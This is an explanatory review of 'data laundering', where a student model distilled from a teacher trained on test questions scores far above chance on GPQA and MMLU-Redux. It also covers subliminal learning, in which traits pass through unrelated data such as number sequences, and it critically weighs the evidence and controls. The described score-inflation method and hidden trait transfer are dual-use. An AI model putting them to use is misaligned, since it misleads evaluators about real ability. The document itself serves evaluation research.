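# Data laundering: how distillation from a test-trained teacher inflates benchmark scores

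## How a student can learn test answers it never saw

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. On questions with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25% right, which is called the chance level. A score above that level is supposed to reflect how well the model handles questions that are new to it. But if test questions or answers get into the model's training data, which is called contamination, the model can answer from memory.

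Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and benchmark questions circulate on the web. Researchers also give test questions to commercial models when evaluating those models. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) cites a review in which about 42% of papers had exposed benchmark data to models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers can search their training data for text that overlaps with the test, but simple rephrasing of the questions can defeat the search.

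The contamination discussed so far is direct, meaning that the model being scored trained on the test questions. Mansurov and colleagues described an indirect route, which they called data laundering. A first model trains on the test questions, a second model learns to imitate the first on other material, and the second model takes the test. In one of their experiments, a very small language model scored about 74% on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, without training on any of those questions.

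### Distillation and the three steps

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to pass the abilities of a large model to a smaller one that costs less to run. They choose a body of data, the transfer set, and adjust the student until its outputs on that data resemble the teacher's.

How much information the student receives depends on the form of the teacher's outputs. Suppose the teacher gives the four options of a question, A to D, raw scores (logits) of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of about 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. Together, the probabilities form a soft label, which contains the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers as well as its first choice. A hard label contains only the correct answer. Developers who have no access to the teacher's logits, for instance because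 a company sells only the model's text, can still use sequence distillation, in which the student trains on text that the teacher has written.

Mansurov and colleagues modelled their procedure on money laundering, in which criminals put illegal cash into the financial system (placement), move it through transactions that hide its origin (layering), and bring it back as apparently legitimate income (integration). In data laundering, placement means training the teacher on the benchmark's test questions and answers. Layering means distilling the teacher into a student on a transfer set that contains none of the benchmark's questions, such as MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. In integration, the student takes the benchmark, and its score appears to reflect real ability. The name can be confusing because critics of AI companies have also used "data laundering" to mean routing copyrighted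 works into commercial products through academic datasets.

During layering the student learns from two signals at once. The questions in the transfer set have correct answers of their own, and the teacher supplies its logits. Training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

L = (1 − α)·L_hard + α·L_soft

L_hard is large when the student gives low probability to the correct answer to a transfer question. L_soft is large when the student's outputs differ from the teacher's. Mansurov and colleagues measured that difference as either the squared gap between logits or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When α = 0, the student learns only from the correct answers, so no test knowledge can pass from the teacher. When α = 1, the student learns only to match the teacher's outputs.

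A developer can launder test data unknowingly, because a teacher with undisclosed training data may be contaminated, and searching the transfer set for test questions will find nothing. A good teacher also passes on real ability, so an experimenter cannot tell from a high score alone how much test knowledge leaked. Separating the two effects requires a clean-teacher control, which repeats the same distillation with a teacher that has not seen the test. The laundering gain is the student's score with the contaminated teacher minus its score with the clean one. If those scores are 40% and 30%, the laundering gain is 10 percentage points, even though both may be well above chance.

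### Why the transfer is possible

A very small model can show how a student trained on medical questions could learn the answers to a physics exam. Suppose the teacher has two weights, 3 and −1. It multiplies each of an input's two numbers by the corresponding weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. Suppose also that the input (0, 1) is a test item whose correct answer is "no". The teacher answers it correctly because the total is 3·0 + (−1)·1 = −1.

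The student never receives that item. It receives the teacher's scores on two others, which are 2 on (1, 1) and 4 on (1, −1). If the student is also a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, it can match those scores only if

w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ − w₂ = 4.

The solution is w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. The student now has the teacher's weights, so it gives the same answer as the teacher on every input, including −1 on (0, 1).

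The student needed the sizes of the teacher's scores, not just hard labels, to determine the weights. The teacher answers "yes" to both inputs in the transfer set, but so does a model with weights (3, 1), which scores them 4 and 2. That model gives +1 on the test item, which is wrong.

Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and a student adjusts its own gradually, without solving equations. But a network uses the same weights for many inputs, so training a teacher on test answers can also shift its outputs on unrelated questions. It takes experiments to find out whether a student can recover the test answers from those shifts.

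### Memorised answers in soft labels

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, studied this with data that a model can only memorise. They paired random inputs with random labels, so knowing one item's label doesn't help predict another's. A teacher memorised the whole set. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the items and tested it on the rest. Any score above chance on the rest had to come from the teacher.

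In the simplest case, the inputs were points in a plane with three possible labels. Students trained only on the hard labels for 60% of the points got about 30% of the others right, roughly what guessing would give. Students trained on soft labels got about 50%. With 20 possible labels, students got about 6% with hard labels and 66% with soft labels.

The softmax has a setting called the temperature, which divides the logits before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 give the spread above, from 83% down to 2%. At 10, they give about 31%, 25%, 23% and 21%, so the differences among the unlikely answers become a larger part of what the student must match. Near zero, the top answer takes almost all the probability and the soft label effectively becomes a hard one. As the temperature increases without limit, the probabilities become equal and the label loses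 its information about the answers.

Behrens and Zdeborová showed the effect of temperature on a task that does have a rule, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped before it had worked out the rule. At a temperature of 10, students trained on enough of its soft labels scored 100% on sums that the teacher had memorised but the students had not seen. On sums the teacher had not seen either, the students did no better than the teacher, so they had learned its memorised answers but not how to add. At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher's influence disappeared, and some students worked out the rule themselves.

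For logistic regression, a linear model much like the worked example, Behrens and Zdeborová could say exactly when full recovery happens. Let d be the number of weights, n the number of items the teacher memorises, and ρ the share of those items in the student's transfer set. Two conditions apply when there are two possible labels:

- The teacher must be able to memorise the items. A classical result, Cover's theorem, puts the limit for random labels at about n = 2d.
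- The student must have at least as many scores as there are weights, just as the worked example needed two scores for two weights. That means ρn ≥ d, or n/d ≥ 1/ρ.

A student with 80% of the items can therefore recover the rest when n/d lies between 1.25 and 2. In experiments with 1,600 weights, full recovery began at about 1.26, and the teacher could no longer memorize all the items beyond about 1.96. Below the lower threshold, the student can still do better than chance on the unseen items without recovering them all. If ρ is less than one half, the two conditions cannot both hold, so full recovery is impossible.

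Some students with a hidden layer memorised the soft labels and scored only somewhat above chance on the withheld items. Others, given more data, jumped abruptly to 100% during training. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* links perfect scores in these simple models to recovery of the teacher's entire function, meaning that the student gives the teacher's answer on every possible input.

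Two further tests showed where the information was. With 100 possible labels, Behrens and Zdeborová removed every item with a certain label from the student's training data but kept that label's entry in the soft labels of the other items. The student still did well on hidden items with the missing label. When they instead erased the entry from the other items' soft labels, accuracy on that label collapsed. The teacher's soft labels for other items therefore contained information about that label. Even the smallest entries mattered. In settings where the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher, deleting one of the 100 entries seriously hurt the student's performance.

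Behrens and Zdeborová's last experiment used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. Students that received soft labels for 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences got 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest right, respectively, compared with 0.1% for guessing. No setting they tried led GPT-2 to recover all the remaining labels.

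This is strong evidence that soft labels can leak memorised answers, but the set-up makes leaking easier than data laundering does. The students trained on part of the teacher's own dataset, so their inputs were similar to the hidden ones, and the teacher had memorised the answers to both. In data laundering, the student trains on a different dataset. This makes no difference for the linear teacher, since any two independent inputs determine its two weights. It may matter a lot in a deep network, because inputs of another kind may reveal little about the weights that hold the test answers. The soft labels in the GPT-2 test also had 1,000 entries each, while those for a four-option exam question have only four.

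### Subliminal learning

A separate line of research began by showing that a trait can pass from one language model to another through data unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They called this kind of transfer subliminal learning. The full account appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

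It includes a theorem that bears directly on data laundering. Let a teacher and a student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent, the usual training method, to reduce some loss L_T:

θ_T = θ₀ − ε·∇L_T(θ₀)

The student then takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, and ends at θ_S. If ε is small enough, this step also lowers the teacher's loss, so L_T(θ_S) < L_T(θ₀), unless it is exactly at right angles to the teacher's step, which should almost never happen by chance. If L_T is the error on a benchmark's test questions, a student that imitates the contaminated teacher only on random noise should still get slightly better at the test.

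The proof requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights. Their outputs are identical before the teacher's step, so any difference afterward comes from that step. On a given input, both the size of the difference and the student's correction depend on how sensitive the output is to the teacher's change of weights. When Cloud and colleagues multiply the teacher's and student's updates together, they get a weighted sum of squares, which cannot be negative.

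The theorem guarantees only a lower total loss, so individual answers can still get worse. Suppose both linear models start at (0, 0), the teacher moves slightly towards (3, −1), and the student imitates it on (1, 1) alone. The student moves in the direction (1, 1), which points partly towards the teacher, but its score on (0, 1) becomes positive while the teacher's is negative. The theorem also assumes that each model takes a single step and that the student has the teacher's full logits. The language-model experiments met neither assumption, since they used many training steps on filtered, sampled text, but the trait still passed to the student. Cloud and colleagues say that the precise conditions for the effect in practice remain an open question.

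A cleaner demonstration uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues gave it ten outputs for the digits and 50 extra outputs with no meaning. They trained this network, the teacher, on digit images using only the ten digit outputs. The student started as a copy of the untrained network and learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs, using only images of random noise. It classified digits with high accuracy even though it never received a digit image or label in training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs with just three extra outputs, against 10% by chance.

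Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the mechanism in the theorem still operates after the first step. At each update, they compared the direction that improves imitation with the direction that improves digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, but in 78% of the steps they pointed slightly the same way. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from the update in those steps, accuracy fell to 10% while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, so this small but persistent bias had produced the whole effect.

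The theorem is weakest when teacher and student start from different weights. The student's first step then moves it mostly towards the untrained teacher, and what the teacher has since learned adds only a small correction. The digit experiment supports this, since a student with its own random weights learned nothing about digits. Students that first trained to match the untrained teacher's extra outputs did learn something, though with three extra outputs their accuracy levelled off at about 37%. After this matching, a different architecture did little harm. In language models, Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights. The *Nature* paper therefore limits its claim to teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

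That limit now looks too strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that animal preferences pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though usually much more weakly. When students trained on number sequences from a teacher built on the same model, 97% of runs showed a stronger preference than any control run, and the typical gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. The figures were 14% and 2.5 points between two different architectures. Other results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher named the cat in a few percent of its answers, while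 a Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%.

Training a student on soft labels, meaning the teacher's probabilities, narrows the gap between teacher-student pairs built on the same model and pairs built on different ones. When Tang and colleagues had students match the teacher's probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. However, much of the transfer came through the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, and a teacher that scores options A to D offers no such direct route.

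Researchers have since tested whether students pick up traits closer to test knowledge than a fondness for owls. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examined what a model has learned from a benchmark. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary function that no other training data could contain. The student started from the same base model and trained on word lists and everyday answers with every digit filtered out. When it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best straight-line fit. When it trained on the teacher's text alone, it learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

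Text alone was enough to improve a skill that the student already partly had. Training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to as much as 60%. After the same kind of training, a student built on a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student trained on a clean teacher's answers.

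## The original experiments on GPQA and MMLU-Redux

Mansurov and colleagues tested data laundering on two benchmarks that AI companies use to advertise their models. One, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics, made up of the 198 hardest questions from a larger collection, GPQA. PhD-level experts wrote the questions, according to *GPQA Diamond* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Experts with PhDs get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a catalogue of AI benchmarks.

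The other benchmark, MMLU-Redux, is a corrected portion of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand because the original contained many mistakes. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

For the transfer set, Mansurov and colleagues used either the medical exam questions in MedMCQA or the reading-comprehension exam questions in RACE. Their models were GPT-2, Google's early language model BERT, and Meta's much larger Llama 3 models, which have 1 billion to 8 billion weights. BERT and GPT-2 each came in a 12-layer version and a version cut down to two layers.

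The teachers trained directly on the test questions and answers until they scored between 93% and 100%. The BERT and GPT-2 students then trained on 20,000 questions from a transfer set. In the main comparison, α was 1, so these students learned only from the teacher's logits.

### Main results

The table gives the students' scores in percent, as reported by Mansurov and colleagues. Each score is an average of three runs, except in the last row, where each is from a single run.

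| Student | Teacher | GPQA, via MedMCQA | GPQA, via RACE | MMLU-Redux, via MedMCQA | MMLU-Redux, via RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 73.94 | 69.16 | 62.31 | 47.14 |
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 59.39 | 46.44 | 47.00 | 38.49 |
| BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 69.74 | 32.84 | 52.28 | 47.33 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | GPT-2, 2 layers | 43.01 | 35.35 | 33.17 | 32.49 |
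| GPT-2, 12 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | 50.34 | 41.07 | 39.06 | 37.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | 35.85 | 32.32 | 40.48 | 39.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.39 | 35.35 | 47.48 | 44.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.50 | 30.40 | 36.96 | 37.26 |

Two-layer models trained on the transfer sets without a teacher scored near chance. On GPQA Diamond, BERT scored 25.76% and GPT-2 scored 26.78%, and both scored about 25% on MMLU-Redux.

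Among the students, one of the smallest scored highest on GPQA, at 73.94%. Its teacher scored 95.45%, so the student recovered about 69% of the teacher's advantage over guessing. The 12-layer GPT-2 student recovered about a third of its teacher's advantage.

In their abstract, Mansurov and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 75%". That figure comes from a single run in which the student answered 148 of the 198 questions correctly (74.75%). They compared the laundered score with published results for leading 2024 models, including 77.3% for OpenAI's o1, 59.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50.6% for GPT-4o. A score of 74% is no longer close to the best. Vals AI, which tests AI models, listed a top score of 95.45% in *GPQA Diamond* as of September 1, 2026, and has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

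Published scores also depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. The laundered BERT clearly scored in the range of the leading models of its time, but the exact gap between its score and any one of theirs means little.

Mansurov and colleagues also noted that smaller BERT models often did better than larger ones, and suggested that BERT's design may help it compress a teacher's knowledge. But the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, was 50 times as high with the 2-layer teacher as with the 12-layer teacher, and the number of questions per update and the length of training also differed. Among the students of the 12-layer teacher, which all trained with the same settings, the 12-layer student beat the 2-layer one in three of four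 comparisons. It may have had the advantage of starting from the same weights as its teacher.

### How much luck can explain

A model that guesses on 198 four-option questions will rarely get exactly 25% right. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the score, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 198) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. Roughly 95% of guessing models would therefore score between 19% and 31%. The 2-layer BERT's 73.94% is about 16 standard errors above chance, so luck cannot explain it. A score of 30% could easily come from guessing.

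For the three-run averages, Mansurov and colleagues give much smaller margins, such as ±0.73 points for the best BERT student. These margins measure how much the score varied between training runs on the same 198 questions, but leave out the uncertainty from having so few questions. Most of the variations below are single runs, and a 3-point gap between two of them is only six questions.

MMLU-Redux scores are less noisy than GPQA Diamond scores because MMLU-Redux has many more questions. With 5,700 questions, the standard error at chance is about 0.6 points. Mansurov and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but even with 2,000 the standard error would be below 1 point. The 2-layer GPT-2's 33% on MMLU-Redux is therefore better evidence of transfer than a similar score on GPQA Diamond would be.

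### Changing the recipe

Mansurov and colleagues varied α, the weight on the teacher's logits, from 0 to 1 for the 2-layer models, using MedMCQA and testing on GPQA Diamond. They also compared the two ways of measuring the difference between student and teacher. BERT's scores were as follows:

| α | Squared gap between logits | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.76% | 25.76% |
| 0.1 | 48.48% | 32.32% |
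| 0.5 | 68.18% | 56.57% |
| 1 | 74.75% | 71.72% |

The student at α = 0 is a control. It trained on the same medical questions but received nothing from the teacher, and it stayed at chance. BERT therefore did not learn the answers to GPQA from the medical questions alone.

At α = 0.1, the choice of penalty makes a difference of 16 points, probably because the two penalties have different scales. Suppose the teacher's logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, and an untrained student gives all four options a logit of 0. The average squared gap between their logits is (16 + 4 + 1 + 0)/4 = 5.25, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.8 at a temperature of 1. The penalty for missing the correct answer is about 1.4 in both cases. With α = 0.1, the teacher's part makes up about 6% of the total penalty with the divergence but about 30% with the squared gap, so the teacher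 can have a large influence even when α is small.

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that test knowledge leaks at every value of α above zero. The BERT scores support this, but the GPT-2 scores are less clear. GPT-2 peaked at 42.93% with α = 0.6, well above chance, but at α = 0.1 it scored about 30% to 31%, which is within the range expected from guessing.

Another experiment ran five rounds of distillation, with each student becoming the next student's teacher. With α = 1, BERT's score fell only from 74.75% to 72.22%. Contamination could therefore reach a model through a chain of teachers in which only the first had trained on the test. With α = 0.6, the score fell from 70.71% to 54.04%, probably because each new student also learned from MedMCQA's correct answers and drifted further from the original teacher. GPT-2 lost between 3 and 5 points at either setting, which is too little to show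 a difference between the two settings.

Using more transfer questions also raised scores, although a few hundred were enough for substantial leakage. With α = 1, BERT scored 48.99% with 500 questions, 65.15% with 5,000, and about 74% with 20,000 or more. However, every run made ten passes through its data with 32 questions per update, so the student received about 160 updates with 500 questions and 6,250 with 20,000. The students with little data may have needed more training rather than more questions.

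GPT-2 scored 29.80% with 500 questions, which Mansurov and colleagues describe as well above chance. That score is 59 correct answers, and guessing would give about 50 on average, so luck could account for the difference.

### Transfer through meaningless text

Mansurov and colleagues also replaced parts of MedMCQA with meaningless text to find out whether the content of the transfer set matters. They used the pair of 2-layer BERT models with α = 1, which had scored 74.75% with the original questions. The student's GPQA scores were:

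- 56.57% with the real questions and random characters as answer options
- 50.00% with the real questions and the same string of the letter "a" for every option
- 48.99% with random characters for both questions and options
- 28.65% with one repeated character for all questions and options

In the third and most striking result, a student whose training inputs were only random characters answered almost half of a graduate-level science test correctly, nearly 8 standard errors above chance. This resembles the earlier experiment in which a student learned to recognise digits from random noise.

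Even when the options are identical, the teacher's logits can change from question to question, and a student trained on the squared gap has to match those changes. This is how the student could still score 50%. When the questions are identical as well, the teacher gives the same output every time, and the student has almost nothing to learn from. The resulting 28.65% is only 1.2 standard errors above chance, so it provides no real evidence for Mansurov and colleagues' interpretation that some knowledge still passed to the student.

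MedMCQA worked better than RACE in 15 of the 16 comparisons in the main table. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that this is because MedMCQA is closer to the benchmarks in subject matter. To check, they used a language model to rate how similar the questions in each transfer set were to those in GPQA. They found 47 pairs above their threshold for MedMCQA and two for RACE, although average similarity did not differ strongly. They also compared vocabulary and found 162 matches for MedMCQA and 15 for RACE.

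Similar subject matter may help, but it can't be necessary, because random characters have no subject and still preserved about half of BERT's gain over chance. The drop in scores from switching to RACE also varied in ways that similarity alone doesn't explain. On GPQA, the 2-layer BERT pair lost 5 points and the 12-layer pair lost 37. On MMLU-Redux, the 2-layer pair lost 15 points and the 12-layer pair only 5. RACE also differs from MedMCQA in format, since its questions refer to a reading passage, and none of the experiments separates the effect of format from that of subject.

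### Narrow teachers and capable students

The BERT and GPT-2 teachers had general language training, but the test was the only exam they were trained to answer. They had little medical knowledge, so their logits on a medical question mostly reflect what they learned from the test. A commercial model trained on trillions of words that included the same test questions would answer many medical questions from medical knowledge, and the test would probably affect its outputs much less. Mansurov and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets let their models become "experts" on one benchmark, and that larger and more varied data might weaken the effect.

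This narrowness does make the BERT and GPT-2 results easier to interpret. Mansurov and colleagues did not run a clean-teacher control, but a clean teacher of this kind would score near chance on GPQA and have no scientific ability to pass on. Almost all of the student's gain must therefore come from the teacher's training on the test. In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) nevertheless criticise the choice of the cut-down BERT as a student.

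The missing control matters much more for the Llama models, which are closer to those that developers distil in practice, because they could already answer some of the questions. Mansurov and colleagues give no scores for the same models before distillation. The nearest substitute is in *Llama-3.2-1B*, a document that accompanies Meta's model. It reports that the versions trained to follow instructions scored 27.2% (1B) and 32.8% (3B) on GPQA. With the 3B teacher and MedMCQA, the laundered 1B and 3B students scored 35.85% and 39.39%, about 9 and 7 points higher. With the 8B teacher, the 1B student was only about 4 points above Meta's figure.

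These gaps are at best rough estimates of how much laundering raised the scores. Meta doesn't state which GPQA questions it used, and Mansurov and colleagues don't say whether they started from the instruction-trained versions. The standard error is about 3 points, so even the larger gaps are modest.

The 3B student's score shows no sign of inflation. The laundered student scored 47.48% on MMLU-Redux, at least 10 points below the MMLU scores Meta reports for the original model, which are 58% before instruction training and 63.4% after it. The 1B student scored 40.48%, between Meta's two figures for that model, 32.2% and 49.3%. These scores are not directly comparable with Meta's, because the question sets differ and Meta showed its models five example questions first. One possible reason for the 3B student's lower score is that imitating a teacher trained so heavily on one test damaged abilities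 the student already had.

Even the original Llama models may not be a clean baseline, because Meta trained the 1B and 3B versions partly on the logits of its larger Llama 3.1 models, which is itself a form of distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, a later paper by Mansurov, Aji and other co-authors, added scores from before distillation and a clean-teacher control, using Qwen and Gemma models.

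### Whether the students gained real ability

Mansurov and colleagues say that laundering raised the scores "without developing genuine reasoning capabilities". They could have tested this directly by giving the laundered students new questions of the same kind, such as the GPQA questions outside the Diamond set, but they report no such test. A student that had only absorbed the test answers would fall back to about 25% on the new questions.

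For BERT, the indirect evidence is strong. The model stayed at chance when it trained on medical questions without the teacher, and random characters cannot teach it physics. Its teacher had learned science only from the answers to 198 questions, which is very little material for learning to answer graduate-level questions in general.

But the teacher may have learned shortcuts as well as individual answers. If correct options in GPQA tended to be longer or more carefully worded, for example, a teacher could learn to prefer such options and pass that preference to the student. The student would then do better on other GPQA questions too, without any scientific reasoning. Testing the student on new questions from the same collection would show how much of the 74% came from memorised answers and how much from shortcuts. For the Llama students, the same test would also help separate the effect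 of leaked answers from the ability they had before distillation.

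## Later experiments and why their results differ

The main challenge to the original results comes from Luo and colleagues, who measured laundering on eight classification benchmarks and found little of it on most of them. In a classification task, a model assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Unlike GPQA, these benchmarks usually come with labelled training examples, and developers normally train a model on them before testing it. A student can therefore learn the task from these examples, without leaked test data, and laundering can only add to a score that is already above chance.

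### Clean and contaminated teachers compared

Luo and colleagues trained two BERT teachers for each benchmark. The clean teacher used the original training set. For the contaminated teacher, they replaced some training examples with the test set, keeping the total number the same. They then trained a separate DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each teacher's soft labels for the clean training set. To measure the effect of direct contamination on the same model, they also trained DistilBERT without a teacher, once on the clean data and once on the contaminated data.

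Laundering raised accuracy less than direct contamination did on all eight benchmarks, and its gain was statistically significant on only two. A gain that wasn't significant could still be real but small. Limited room for improvement can't explain why laundering raised accuracy less, because the same ceiling applied to both methods.

Luo and colleagues concluded that laundering is a distinct effect rather than a weaker version of direct contamination. They calculated how much each kind of contamination changed the model's probability of error on each test item. A weaker version should help most on the same items as direct contamination, but the two sets of changes were only weakly correlated.

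That conclusion is less certain than the main result, because noise also weakens a correlation. Suppose the two effects matched perfectly, but only a tenth of the variation in the measured laundering effects was real. The measured correlation would then be at most about √0.1, or 0.32. Small effects tend to be noisy, so the correlation could be weak even if the two effects had the same cause.

### The gap between training and test data

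Laundering appeared mainly on benchmarks whose training examples differ a lot from their test examples. To test whether this difference was the cause, Luo and colleagues took two benchmarks with negligible laundering, sorted the training examples by their similarity to the test set, and repeated the experiment with training examples that were less and less similar to the test examples. Laundering became more significant as the difference grew.

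A likely reason is that a wider gap between the clean teacher's training data and the test leaves the contaminated teacher with more knowledge that the clean teacher lacks. Suppose a test consists of film reviews. A clean teacher trained on other film reviews will already label most of the test correctly, so training on the test adds little. A clean teacher trained only on restaurant reviews will make more mistakes, so a contaminated teacher that was also trained on the test has more to pass on to its student.

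This seems to conflict with the original experiments, in which MedMCQA's medical questions usually transferred more than RACE's reading exercises, although MedMCQA is closer to GPQA. But the baselines behaved differently. The classification students learned the task from their transfer set, so a set close to the test also raised the clean student's score and left less for laundering to add. BERT stayed at chance on GPQA after training on the medical questions without a teacher, so closeness did not raise its baseline. The closer set may still have helped the teacher's test knowledge reach the student.

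The original experiments were an extreme case of this gap, since none of their transfer sets could teach a student to answer GPQA. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general rule about the gap.

Luo and colleagues also argue that the original experiments' results are hard to tell from noise because the two-layer student started close to random guessing. It was made by removing most of the layers from a 12-layer BERT and had no general language training at that size. The objection is reasonable for the weaker GPT-2 scores, but BERT's 74% on GPQA is far too high to be luck. The choice of student does limit how widely the result applies, since developers rarely distil into a model with so little ability of its own.

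### Distillation as a filter

Luo and colleagues conclude that distillation mostly removes contamination. If they are right, a developer who suspects that a model was trained on the test could distil it on clean data and get a student whose score is less inflated.

Research on word-for-word memorisation gives this some support. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a teacher with 12 billion weights and a student with 1.4 billion on the same million passages of web text. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given 50 tokens (words or parts of words) reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a student-sized model trained without a teacher had not. The student reproduced only 18 of them.

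Borkar and colleagues attribute the filtering to how the student learns. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the exact next word a high probability, even in passages that are hard for it to predict. A student trained on soft labels can learn flatter probabilities when it cannot match the teacher's confidence. When the student was trained on the teacher's text instead, it reproduced 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, 2.7 times as many as with soft labels.

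This is only indirect evidence about laundering, because the student trained on the same passages as the teacher. Reproducing 50 tokens exactly is also much harder than choosing one of four options, so a student could fail the first task and still retain enough to pick the right answer. The filtering also doesn't happen in every setting. *On the Inheritance of Memorization in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that, in machine translation, students trained on a teacher's text memorised more than models of the same size trained without a teacher.

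### A clean-teacher control on GPQA

Mansurov and Aji returned to the subject in October 2026, with three other co-authors, in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They used newer models, with Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B as teachers. They trained each teacher on the 448 questions of GPQA's main set, which includes all 198 Diamond questions. They changed the order of the options between training and testing, so remembering that the answer was "C" would not help. After this training, the teachers scored 57% and 65% on GPQA Diamond, up from 24% and 29%.

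Each teacher taught two students, one built on the same original model as the teacher and one on a smaller model from the same family. The transfer set was either 3,000 of the teacher's answers to open questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, or 3,000 number sequences it had written. With each set, the students learned either from the text alone or from the teacher's logits.

Average GPQA scores rose by 4.8 points with Dolly, whether the students learned from text or logits. With number sequences, they rose by 3.2 points for students trained on text and 1.9 for those trained on logits. Fifteen of the 16 individual scores went up, and the score of Gemma-4B trained on logits for number sequences fell by half a point, or one question.

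The co-authors ran a clean-teacher control on the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, which had scored 26.26% before distillation. The laundering gains, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Transfer set | Student learned from | Clean teacher | Contaminated teacher | Laundering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | Text | 28.28% | 29.80% | 1.52 |
| Number sequences | Logits | 28.28% | 29.29% | 1.01 |
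| Dolly answers | Text | 26.26% | 31.31% | 5.05 |
| Dolly answers | Logits | 25.76% | 29.80% | 4.04 |

The gains for number sequences amount to three and two questions, which is no evidence of laundering. The gains for Dolly amount to ten and eight questions. A single GPQA Diamond score has a sampling error of about 3 points, and the difference between two scores has an error of about 4.4 points if the models answer independently. The error of the difference is smaller if the models tend to get the same questions right, as two students with the same starting weights probably do. But each result comes from a single training run, and the students started near chance.

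The consistency of the 15 increases is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four results for a given student are compared with the same starting score. If that score was low by chance, all four would look like improvements. The average gain of 4.8 points for Dolly, across four students, is stronger evidence, but it is small compared with the teachers' gains. No student built on the same model as its teacher gained more than about a fifth as much as the teacher had.

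The control also doesn't rule out another explanation. The contaminated teacher was trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, while the clean teacher had no extra training. If some of that skill passed to the student, its score could rise without any leak of GPQA answers.

Results on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, suggest that this can happen. The teachers in that experiment trained on 1,119 questions from ARC's training set and none from its test set, so this training could not have leaked test answers to the student. Qwen3-0.6B still scored between 3.5 and 8.9 points higher with the ARC-trained teacher than with the clean one. The student must have learned something more general than test answers, such as school science or a better way of handling multiple-choice questions.

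A better control for GPQA would be a teacher trained in the same format on the 250 main-set questions outside Diamond. If its student gained as much as the contaminated teacher's student, the gain would not depend on the teacher having trained on the test questions. If the student gained nothing, the case for laundering would be much stronger.

The Gemma students' scores on ARC barely changed. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* suggests that Gemma-4B was already close to its ceiling at 89.4%. A simpler explanation is that its teacher had not improved either, scoring 88.6% after training on ARC.

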